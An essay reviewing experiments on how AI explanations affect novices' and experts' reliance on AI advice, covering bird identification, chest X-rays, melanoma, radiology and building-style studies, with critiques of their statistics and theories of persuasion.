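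Kayser and colleagues tested 85 doctors and medical students on 80 X-rays each, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Explanations helped when good ones came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice. Poor explanations of right advice made people less accurate, and good explanations of wrong advice led them to agree with it. The participants were trained to read chest X-rays but weren't specialists, so they fell between novices and experts. The bird experiment compared novices and experts directly.

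### How the bird experiment worked

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and from an online panel of people working in fields such as nature and science, so even the novices probably knew something about birds. Everyone first tried to identify three easy birds, such as a Herring Gull, and three hard ones, such as a female Hooded Warbler, which looks very different from the male, without help. The researchers scored their answers on both family and species, and an algorithm sorted people into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 novices, who averaged 39%.

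This tests the task itself, but with only six birds, some people near the boundary probably ended up in the wrong group.

Each person then identified 12 more birds, three for each combination in the table. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and explanation, and answered again, without learning whether they were right. About half saw text explanations, and the rest saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. Nobody saw advice without an explanation.

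A model generated the text explanations, and the researchers selected ones that contradicted a field guide's account of the species the AI had named, such as one that gave a Cerulean Warbler a grey head. For the similar-case explanations, they selected cases where at least two of the three photographs showed some other species. The photographs weren't labeled with species names, so people had to recognize the birds or at least notice that they looked different.

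Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Assertive explanations used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", hesitant ones used "might be" or "appears to be", and neutral ones used neither kind of wording. Tone had no detectable effect on whether people followed the AI, with p-values between .58 and .86. When asked what tone they would prefer, 31 of the 136 participants wanted it to reflect the AI's confidence. In the experiment, each tone appeared equally often with right and wrong advice, so tone was no guide to whether the advice was right.

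The researchers measured appropriate reliance with two rates, both of which should be high:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A low first rate is under-reliance, and a low second rate is over-reliance as counted by switches.

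### What novices and experts did with mismatched explanations

The clearest results come from the similar photographs:

| Effect of photographs that didn't match the advice | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 26 points lower (p = .01) | 16 points lower (p = .10) |
| Relative self-reliance | No significant change | 28 points higher, from 29% to 57% (p < .001) |

Mismatched photographs made novices less willing to adopt correct advice, and probably had the same effect on experts. The novices' reaction suggests that they could also see when an explanation was bad. In about 90% of the cases with correct advice and mismatched photographs, the three photographs didn't all show the same species, and a novice can notice that three birds look different from each other without being able to name any of them.

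Experts also responded to the photographs when the advice was wrong. When the three photographs matched the AI's wrong answer, experts who had started with the right answer kept it only 29% of the time, compared with 57% when the photographs didn't match. Without a group that saw no explanation, we can't tell how much of this difference came from matching photographs misleading experts and how much came from mismatched ones alerting them to the error. The difference is still good evidence that explanations can affect experts' over-reliance. Unlike most of the doctors diagnosing skin disease, these experts had correct initial answers that wrong advice could lead them to abandon.

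Subtracting the reported gains from the final scores shows that novices identified only about 7% of the 12 birds before seeing the advice, compared with about 47% for experts. Together the novices had about 46 right first answers, spread over four combinations and two kinds of explanation, or roughly six for each pairing. We can therefore learn very little from the lack of a significant change in their self-reliance.

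Text mattered less by these measures. When the text didn't match the advice, novices' relative AI reliance fell by only 3 points (p = .68), and experts' relative self-reliance was 9 points lower (p = .41). But the novices' accuracy suggests a larger effect. Over all the birds, it was 48.8% with matching text and 42.9% with mismatched text. Novices were hardly ever right when the AI was wrong, so nearly all of that 6-point drop must come from the half of the birds where the AI was right, and on those birds the drop would be about 12 points. The same calculation for photographs gives 25 points, close to the reported 26, so the 3-point figure for text may be too low.

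Morrison and colleagues conclude that the explanation's correctness affects relative AI reliance more among novices than among experts. Their interaction tests gave p-values of .05 for text and .03 for photographs. The photograph result is less convincing than it looks, because the simple effects of 26 points for novices and 16 for experts differ by 10 points, with a standard error of roughly 14 and a p-value of about .5. The statistical model behind the p-value of .03 also implies that matching photographs made practically no difference to experts, which conflicts with their 16-point effect. One possible reason is that the model included birds that people had already identified correctly, where they had no wrong answer to change.

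The researchers also combine the two changes into a single measure, which they call deception of reliance:

√(change in relative AI reliance² + change in relative self-reliance²)

For experts who saw photographs, this is √(0.16² + 0.28²) = 0.32, compared with 0.26 for novices. With text, it is 0.11 for experts and 0.06 for novices. Squaring removes the direction of each change, so the help mismatched photographs give experts in keeping their right answers counts as deception. Experts therefore appear more deceived than novices, though they were the only group that clearly benefited from the mismatches.

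### When a bad reason is grounds for doubt

Rejecting correct advice because its explanation is bad can be reasonable. If an AI's explanations tend to be worse when its answers are wrong, a bad explanation is a reason to doubt the answer.

The AI in the bird experiment correctly identified 86% of the photographs the researchers selected from. Suppose, with invented rates, that mismatched examples came with 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 photographs, 86 right answers and 56 wrong ones would have mismatched examples. The AI would be right about 61% of the time when the examples didn't match, compared with 90% when they did. An expert who felt 75% sure of a different answer should therefore keep it if the examples didn't match, but give it up if they did.

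Morrison and colleagues removed this connection by showing each person three birds of each combination, so a mismatch was equally common with right and wrong advice. Participants got no feedback that could have taught them this. The design isolates the effect of the explanation well, but it penalizes people for doubting advice after a mismatch, which may be sensible with real systems. The experts' relative AI reliance may have dropped partly because of the same caution that helped them when the AI was wrong.

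The same caution did the novices some harm and hardly any good. They rarely had a right answer of their own to go back to, so they would usually have done better to take the AI's answer even if they doubted its explanation. A novice who thinks the AI has a 61% chance of being right should still follow it if their own guess has a 7% chance.

### A second analysis of the same birdwatchers

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) has the same 136 participants and the same main results, so it is not a replication. It adds an analysis of participants' self-rated preference for verbal or visual information.

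In this analysis, the explanation's correctness again had a stronger effect on novices' relative AI reliance than on experts' (p = .001). Expertise and format also interacted (p = .040). Experts adopted right advice more often with photographs than with text, while novices did so more often with text. But the effect of the explanation's correctness on final accuracy did not differ significantly between novices and experts. The two papers share the same participants, so their agreement doesn't make the findings more certain.

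People who preferred verbal information were 12.5 points less accurate with mismatched text than with matching text, compared with about 6 points for people who preferred visual information. It's plausible that people who rely more on text lose more accuracy when it is wrong. But these figures come from dividing the 69 people who saw text into four groups, so I wouldn't design a system around them.

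### What people learned from wrong explanations

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn false reasons from an AI whose advice is right. In the study, 160 people recruited online classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After reading a description of the three styles, they classified six buildings alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of support, then another six alone. The study randomly assigned 40 people to each kind of support.

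The AI's advice was always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers had it describe features that people could see in the photograph but that belonged to the other styles. To take an invented example, the AI might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but point to its symmetrical front and evenly spaced windows, which are more typical of Georgian buildings. Someone who checked the photograph would find the symmetry and might conclude that it is a sign of Art Nouveau.

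At the end, the researchers asked people to describe each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions for correctness, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterward | Change from first test | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
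| Advice and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm from wrong explanations a misinformation effect, after the finding in psychology that false information can distort memory of an event. The best evidence for it is that people who saw wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who saw only the advice (p = .046). Their descriptions scored 5.4 points lower than those of people who saw right explanations, but that difference wasn't significant (p = .104), and neither was the difference from people who had no AI (p = .241).

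The evidence that wrong explanations made people worse at classifying buildings on their own is much weaker. In the final test, the group that had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than the group that had seen right ones (p = .085). Most of that gap existed before anyone had seen an explanation. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score gives first-test scores of about 52% and 59%, a gap of 6.7 points. The groups' improvements differed by only 2.5 points, or about one-seventh of a building (p = .971).

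Spitzer and colleagues also point out that when the AI was taken away, accuracy fell most in the group that saw wrong explanations, by 22.7 points, compared with 22.5 for the group that saw only advice and 20.0 for the group that saw right explanations. But these people had just lost an AI that was right every time, so a large drop was inevitable and doesn't show that they had forgotten or mislearned anything. Accuracy also fell by 9.6 points among people who never had AI, perhaps because they could reopen the descriptions of the styles during the main task.

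People in the wrong-explanation group learned to recognize the buildings nearly as well as the others, but probably described them less accurately. They could learn what Art Nouveau looks like from the 12 correctly labeled photographs they saw, even if the text described the wrong features. They might do worse on unusual buildings, where a false rule such as "symmetry means Art Nouveau" would mislead them. The chance to check the correct descriptions probably also limited the harm, and people using a chatbot at home often have no such descriptions to check.

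The experiment can't show whether novices are more vulnerable to this than experts. The researchers chose a task that most people know little about and used the first test to check that the groups started at a similar level. They didn't compare people who did well on that test with people who did badly.

### Dropping good advice or learning a bad reason

In the bird experiment, experts seemed to adopt right advice less often when the photographs didn't match it, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = .10). Novices did the same, probably to at least the same extent. The problem therefore doesn't seem specific to experts, although one might expect experts to drop good advice because its reason is bad, and novices to keep the advice and learn the bad reason.

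The second half has some support when the explanation is text. In the building experiment, people with wrong explanations still followed the AI's advice 86% of the time, about 2 percentage points less than people with no explanation (p = .293), and they described the styles somewhat less well. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which most participants tried to reconcile a flawed explanation with the AI's right answer rather than immediately doubting the answer. Nobody in the building experiment was an expert, so calling this a novice's mistake is still a guess, though a reasonable one, because an architect already knows what a Georgian house looks like and has less to learn from a false description.

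A fairly simple experiment could test both halves. Researchers could give architects and lay people the same correct advice with the same wrong explanations, and ask them to judge the advice and the explanation separately. They could then test everyone without the AI, including on buildings that the wrong explanations would lead them to misclassify. I expect the architects would reject more of the explanations, but I'm much less sure whether they would also reject more of the advice.

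## How far the difference between novices and experts holds across studies

Medical researchers have compared more and less expert users of AI advice many times. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, 34 of which examined expertise. The number of studies with each result was:

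| Question | Experts more | Non-experts more | Similar, or no clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose performance did AI improve more? | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Who followed the AI's advice more? | 0 | 5 | 5 |

(The review's discussion gives the total for the first row as 16, but the counts add up to 17.)

The studies had to involve health professionals with knowledge relevant to the task, so the "non-experts" were mostly people such as residents and general physicians. The counts don't cover lay people. They are therefore more useful to a hospital choosing software for its junior doctors than to a company building a symptom checker for the public.

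Counting studies is also a crude way to combine them, because a small study that detects no difference counts as much as a large one that rules it out. Suppose non-experts gain more in every setting, but each study has only a 35% chance of detecting the difference. About 6 of the 17 studies would then report a difference and 11 would not, which is close to the real counts. But chance would rarely produce a clear result in the opposite direction, so the two studies in which experts gained more suggest that which group gains more depends on the setting. The split of six to two also isn't strong evidence that non-experts generally gain more. If each of those eight studies were equally likely to favor either group, a split at least that uneven would happen about 29% of the time.

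Most of these comparisons are also about AI assistance as a whole. According to a table in Jackson and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 14 of the 34 studies of expertise also examined explanations, but only 3 of the 17 that compared gains in performance did. Non-experts gained more in all three, but this could easily be a coincidence. A study can also examine both expertise and explanations without testing whether expertise changes the effect of explanations.

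The average effect of explanations on clinicians is unclear. Of the 13 studies in the review that measured it, 5 found that explanations improved performance, 6 found no effect and 2 found that explanations made performance worse. The evidence on whether the effect depends on expertise is even less clear, which is not surprising because a difference in effect between groups is harder to detect than an average effect.

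One of the nine studies that found similar gains is *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays. Some benefited from AI much more than others, but years of experience, specializing in chest radiology and experience with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit more.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

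Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) directly tested an explanation in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in doing so. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On a random half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. Some doctors believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

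The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = .120). Only the first effect is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the groups differ. The effects differ by 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 and a p-value of about .5. Gaube and colleagues did not include an interaction between arrows and expertise in their statistical model. Their title is correct that non-radiologists benefited, but the data are quite compatible with radiologists benefiting just as much.

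The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labeled as coming from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other doctors. If the arrows had raised accuracy from 80% to 85.7% for non-radiologists and from 90% to 93.4% for radiologists, for example, they would have removed 28% of the non-radiologists' errors and 34% of the radiologists', a larger gain for the radiologists by that measure. The arrows also seemed to help radiologists considerably on the hardest X-ray, although a single case is weak evidence.

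The advice was always right, and doctors gave their diagnosis by agreeing or disagreeing with it. A doctor who agreed with everything without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows therefore reduced under-reliance, at least among the non-radiologists, but they may have done so by making doctors more likely to agree with any advice, which would increase over-reliance when the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that this needs testing, and say that doctors in their earlier experiment with the same X-rays often failed to reject wrong advice.

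The radiologists agreed with the advice more often than the other doctors (p = .001), but Jackson and colleagues appear to count this experiment among the five in which experts followed advice less. If they do, the second row of the table should read one, four and five.

The mix-up points to a bigger problem with that row. Agreement with the AI was the most common measure of clinicians' actions in the review, but people can agree with advice without following it. An expert who ignores the AI will still agree with most of its right answers and few of its wrong ones, because the expert is usually right.

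### Two melanoma studies with different measures of experience

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found a hint of the opposite pattern, with more experienced clinicians gaining more from explanations. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named visible features, such as black dots near the edge of the mole, and outlined them in the image.

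Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with explanations as well. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant (p = .34). But clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain more from explanations, although the correlation was weak (0.2, p = .03).

Clinicians who rarely performed dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone, then lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The AI was right about 81% of the time, so inexperienced clinicians could do well by copying it, and the explanations may have given some of them reasons not to. Chance could also account for the drop. Each clinician judged only about 15 images per phase, so one extra right answer raised a person's score by roughly 7 points. A group that scored unusually well in the second phase would tend to score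 lower in the third, even without explanations.

Another problem is that explanations always came in the last phase, when the clinicians had had more practice and were probably more tired. If practice helped the experienced clinicians more, or fatigue hurt them less, that difference would look like a greater benefit from explanations.

In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and others found almost no correlation between dermatologists' experience and how much they gained from explanations (−0.08, p = .55, 61 dermatologists). They suggest that the result may differ because they measured experience differently. The 2024 study asked how regularly clinicians used dermoscopy and whether they took part in scientific work on it, while the 2025 study asked how many years they had worked as dermatologists. Their explanation is plausible, since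 someone can work in dermatology for ten years and rarely use a dermatoscope.

The later study also used a more accurate AI (86.5% on its test images, compared with 81% for the earlier one), which showed only the explanation it was most confident in. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas the earlier participants also rated their confidence and their trust in the AI. Any of these differences could have made the explanations easier for less experienced people to use.

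The two results may not differ, since a rough comparison of the correlations gives a p-value of about .08. Their average, with more weight on the larger study, is a correlation of about 0.11, which is not significantly different from zero (p ≈ .16). Experience most likely matters little among people who already diagnose skin disease for a living, but these results don't show how much it matters between them and lay people.

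The follow-up also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Those with more experience tended to pause their gaze fewer times, both without explanations (a correlation of −0.44) and with them (−0.31). So experience seems to have affected how they examined the images, even though it didn't predict how much they gained from the explanations.

### Text explanations for general and specialized radiologists

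In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 advice. They had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

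| Format | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (p = .150) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (p = .446) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (p = .001) | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the short answer by 7.2 points (p = .040). Part of this advantage could come from better advice, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for whether the advice and explanation were correct (p = .016). But it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, which were also the cases where the choice of format was least likely to make a difference.

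Radiologists seem to have followed wrong advice no more often when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a short answer. This is encouraging, but each format included only four or five wrong diagnoses, and these did not all involve the same patients. The mistakes GPT-4 made when reasoning step by step may just have been easier to spot.

To see whether specialization mattered, Spitzer and colleagues analyzed the accuracy of 57 general radiologists on all 20 cases and of 66 specialized radiologists on only the cases that matched their specialties. In both analyses, step-by-step reasoning led to higher accuracy than the list of five diagnoses (p = .011 and p = .003). They conclude that the benefit holds even for specialists.

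This is decent evidence that specialists can benefit from step-by-step reasoning, but much weaker evidence about whether they benefit more or less than general radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues report no test of that difference, and the two groups were judged on different cases. The groups also overlapped, because radiologists could name several areas of work. They add up to 123 people in a study of 101, so at least 22 were in both.

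These participants were all experts by most standards, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Their results, like the dermatologists' gains, are evidence against a general rule that experts do better without explanations. The radiologists' text came from the model that had made the diagnosis, unlike the text the primary care doctors saw in the skin experiments. That may make it more useful to someone who knows enough to check it.

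### Other causes of the same pattern

When novices and experts do respond differently, knowledge may not be the reason. Several other differences between the groups could produce the same result:

| Rival cause | Design that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Both groups judge the same cases, and experts also judge some that are as hard for them as the ordinary cases are for novices |
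| Room to improve | The groups are equally accurate without AI, or researchers count changed answers as a share of those that could have changed |
| Age | The groups have similar ages |
| Motivation | Researchers recruit both groups in the same way, for a task that matters equally to both |
| Pay | Both groups get the same reward, or researchers vary it at random within each group |
| AI accuracy | Both groups see the same advice, and researchers vary how often it is right |
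| Dividing line | Researchers measure expertise in several ways and report the result for each |

Few studies rule out more than two or three of these explanations. Gaube and colleagues gave both groups the same X-rays and the same advice, and about half of each group was between 25 and 34 years old. Task, AI accuracy and age are therefore unlikely to explain any difference between their groups, but room to improve could. In the tutor study, the two groups were about equally accurate without AI but differed greatly in age, so age could explain a difference between them, but room to improve is unlikely to.

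Differences in task can also hide an effect of expertise. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled studies of doctors who looked for fractures with AI. Seniority was not significantly related to their performance (p = .165) until the researchers adjusted for whether the images were X-rays or more detailed scans. Senior doctors then performed significantly better (p = .005). These results show how well doctors performed with AI, not how much it helped them, but differences in task could also hide an effect of expertise on gains.

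AI accuracy can matter even when both groups see exactly the same advice. Suppose an explanation makes everyone replace their own answer with the AI's in an extra 20% of cases, regardless of who is right. Their accuracy then changes by:

0.2 × (AI's accuracy − person's own accuracy)

If novices are right 60% of the time, experts 90% and the AI 80%, novices gain 4 percentage points and experts lose 2. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, novices gain 7 points and experts gain 1. The explanation influences both groups equally in each case, but a researcher would conclude from the first experiment that it harms experts and from the second that it helps them.

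Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument about AI assistance. They think expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice, and that whether accepting it helps depends on how good the clinician is compared with the AI. This would explain why the studies in their review disagree about who gains more. It also means a result about who benefits can become outdated when a better AI arrives, even if people's behavior stays the same.

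Motivation is harder to equalize. Gaube and colleagues offered everyone entry in a raffle, while the later melanoma study offered dermatologists credit as collaborators. That credit could be worth much more to a junior doctor building a career than to a clinic director. The problem is worse when a study compares professionals with paid crowd workers.

Ford and Keane compared the same people's responses to familiar and unfamiliar numerals. This rules out differences in age, motivation and pay as explanations, but not differences in task difficulty. Researchers could also recruit novices, teach a random half of them the subject, and then show everyone the same advice and explanations. This would show whether knowledge itself changes how people respond, although a short course wouldn't make novices as expert as dermatologists.

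The effect of where studies draw the line between novices and experts is easier to check. Chanda and others could have tested their explanation for the different results by recording both measures of experience in both melanoma studies.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible because the studies examined different questions. The counts in the review are mainly about who gains from AI and who accepts its advice. Gaube and colleagues tested whether arrows make doctors accept correct advice more often. The melanoma studies measured the effect of explanations on accuracy with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and the radiology experiment mostly compared one format with another. An explanation could help non-radiologists accept correct advice, help experienced dermatologists slightly more than inexperienced ones, and still mislead lay people.

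The X-ray experiment and the first melanoma study come closest to conflicting. The less specialized doctors seemed to gain more from explanations in the X-ray experiment, while the more experienced clinicians seemed to gain more in the melanoma study. But the X-ray experiment didn't show that its groups differed, and the melanoma result is weak and did not recur in the follow-up. Both results could be chance variation around a small difference or none.

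If the true gap between radiologists and other doctors were the 2.25 points that Gaube and colleagues observed, an experiment like theirs would need roughly 4,300 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing each doctor more than six usable X-rays would reduce that number, and harder cases would give the radiologists more room to improve. Comparing doctors with lay people might need far fewer participants, if their responses differ as much as their knowledge does.

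## Why a novice may misread what an expert sees through

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an explanation might mislead a novice but not an expert. More than one could be true, but they lead to different predictions, so researchers can partly tell them apart through experiments.

### Using an explanation as a check or as evidence

Xu told Zewe that experts may check an explanation against what they already think, while novices use it to form an opinion. If this is right, experts should catch bad explanations only on subjects they know, and novices should catch more of them after learning the relevant facts.

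A small example shows how much the difference could matter. (All the numbers are invented.) Suppose a novice and an expert each think a mole is 75% likely to be harmless, so the odds of melanoma are 1 to 3. An AI that is right 70% of the time, for melanomas and harmless moles alike, then says it is melanoma. This advice is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 times as likely if the mole is a melanoma as if it is harmless, so by Bayes' rule both people should multiply their odds by 7/3:

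1/3 × 7/3 = 7/9, or a 44% chance of melanoma

Both should still lean slightly toward harmless. Now the AI adds that the mole is asymmetric. If a language model can find some reason of this kind for any diagnosis, right or wrong, the fact that it found one is no evidence at all. But the novice may count the reason as a second, independent sign, as reliable as the advice itself:

7/9 × 7/3 = 49/27, or 64%

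The novice now thinks the mole is probably cancer. The expert knows that asymmetry is a weak sign and notices that the text mentions nothing stronger. Suppose the text would lack a strong sign in 40% of cases where the AI correctly finds melanoma, but in 80% of its false alarms. The expert's odds then fall by half:

7/9 × 0.4/0.8 = 7/18, or 28%

The same sentence has made the novice more confident in the AI's advice and the expert less confident. Double counting would also make the novice quicker to accept correct advice, which fits the results for lay people judging moles.

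Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of this mistake on people who take an AI's advice. The advice helps if the new information in it outweighs the harm from counting shared information twice. When there is little overlap between what the person and the AI know, the advice helps despite the mistake. With moderate overlap, a strong AI helps and a weak one makes the person's decisions worse. With high overlap, the person does best by deciding alone if the AI is weak and by leaving the decision to it if it is strong.

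In this model, overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has, so experts may have more to double-count than novices do. A doctor who had already noticed the asymmetry could mistake the AI's advice for independent confirmation, while a lay person who hadn't noticed it has less to count twice. Expertise protects people from double counting only if they recognize the overlap.

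In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how 257 medical students updated their beliefs after seeing AI advice. For each of 15 patients, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drug options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong.

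The students clearly gave the AI too much weight, but there is little sign that they counted its explanation as a full second opinion. The researchers used the change in each student's answers to calculate the accuracy the student implicitly assigned to the AI. With explanations, this was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. Explanations raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points, so most of the excess trust was probably there without them. Counting advice that is 73.4% accurate twice would give 88.4%, close to the first figure, but that calculation assumes two options and the students had five.

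An experiment by Dikmen and Burns, which Ford and Keane summarize, provides better evidence that knowledge matters. People without expertise made investment decisions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who also received facts about why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and trusted the AI less. Ford and Keane also cite research in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at fingerprint tasks but no better with upside-down faces. This suggests their advantage came from knowing fingerprints rather than from being more careful in general.

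A little knowledge of a task may not be enough to spot an AI's mistakes. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a theory in which people need to know both which features are relevant and how each affects the answer. The lay people judging moles had learned from their tutorial that asymmetry is relevant. They had probably not learned how often harmless moles are asymmetric, which they needed to know to judge the explanation. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) makes the related point that even an accurate account of how a model works doesn't reveal its errors to someone with no knowledge of the task.

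Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. If so, novices should do about as well as experts when anyone can check the explanation. For example, if an AI says a bill is wrong because two of its items don't add up to the total, a customer can check this as easily as an accountant. The gap between novices and experts should be widest for explanations like the one about the mole, where a novice can easily confirm the stated fact but not its importance.

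One result from Khanna and colleagues doesn't fit this account easily. Among weaker students who were overconfident, explanations raised accuracy by 9.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by only about 2.5 when it was wrong. Among stronger students who were appropriately unsure, explanations raised accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered it by 12.4. If knowledge protects people from bad explanations, the stronger students should have lost less. They had more right answers to lose, which could explain some of the difference. They were also still students, and being unsure may mean they had no firm diagnosis to check the explanation against.

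### Fluent text and the two routes to persuasion

Another possible reason is that well-written text persuades people who can't judge what it says. This idea comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message. The theory describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind.

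On the central route, people examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know, which takes both motivation and ability. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that don't require judging the arguments. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) lists cues such as the number and length of the arguments, the attractiveness of the speaker and the person's own mood. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes the peripheral route as people's default, because it takes less effort.

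A lay person may very much want to know whether a mole is cancer but be unable to judge the reasons given, and so rely on how professional the text sounds. An experienced doctor can judge the reasons but may be too rushed to do so. The theory therefore predicts that experts will also follow bad explanations when they are tired or don't care about the task. According to the 2018 paper, people tend to start thinking carefully about a system only when it violates their expectations. A novice may have no expectations about the diagnosis, so a wrong one may not prompt careful thought.

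Before their loan experiment, Nah and Benbasat used this theory to predict that experts would be harder to persuade than novices. The experts did move less toward the program's conclusions. They also agreed less with each other and rated the program's usefulness at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.5 among novices.

These results don't show which route to persuasion anyone took. Nah and Benbasat point out that novices could be persuaded because the program seemed authoritative (the peripheral route) or because its explanations helped them understand the case (the central route). They also expected experts to examine the arguments with bias, using their knowledge to defend their first opinion. The theory therefore predicts that experts will be harder to persuade, but not that they will be right more often. This fits the findings on tutors judging praise, who rejected more of the AI's advice but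 were no better at choosing which advice to reject.

If fluency persuades people, more persuasive writing should make them follow the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level, and half whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with text that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers expected more persuasive text to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy.

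The results gave little support to either prediction. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with neutral text than when it came alone (p = .03). The increase was only marginally significant with somewhat persuasive text, and seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive text. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on the AI's wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on its right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve.

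A plain, readable reason may be enough to make people follow an AI more, and making it pushier doesn't seem to help. People took much longer to answer after reading the extreme text, perhaps because its exaggerated and manipulative language made them suspicious. The experiment didn't compare novices with experts, so it doesn't show whether fluency works only on people who can't judge the content. Most adults also know something about what helps students pass a course, so the participants were better able to judge the content than a layperson looking at a mole.

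There is some evidence that fluent text sways trained people as well as novices. When Kayser and colleagues compared explanations of chest X-rays with no explanation, text led to over-reliance among doctors and medical students, although a specialist might have resisted its influence.

Novices don't follow every well-written explanation. In the bird experiment, they responded to mismatched photographs, mismatches they could spot without special knowledge. But according to Zewe, non-experts in the skin experiments found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which fits the peripheral route because vague text gives them little to check.

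*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made students less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. This result is also difficult to explain by fluency alone, because if students simply followed fluent text, the correct explanations should have helped too. However, if most students were already getting the answers right, correct explanations may have had too little room to improve accuracy.

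### Reading the format and seeing the feature

Novices may also lack the skills to read an explanation, as when people misread technical charts. If so, they should make the fewest mistakes with the format they find easiest to read. But lay people judging moles lost the most accuracy from wrong advice when it came with text, which is surely easier to read than a heat map. Difficulty may even protect people, since someone who can't make sense of a heat map might ignore it and go back to their own impression of the mole. Xu and colleagues likewise suggest that showing people similar cases encourages them to make comparisons.

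Xu and colleagues also suggest that text could change what people see. A lay person who reads that a mole has an "irregular border" may look again at a slightly uneven edge and see it as irregular. The photograph then seems to confirm the explanation, although the explanation has influenced how the person sees the photograph. The person therefore believes they have checked the AI's claim rather than taken its word for it.

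An expert might resist this because they know how much normal cases vary. Ford and Keane give the example of a handwritten 2 with a loop at the bottom. English readers know it is still a 2, and that a closed loop at the top would make it an 8. Without years of reading Kannada, they can't tell which differences matter in its numerals. If an AI pointed to a small loop as the reason for its answer, they could see the loop but wouldn't know whether it was a normal variation or made the numeral a different number.

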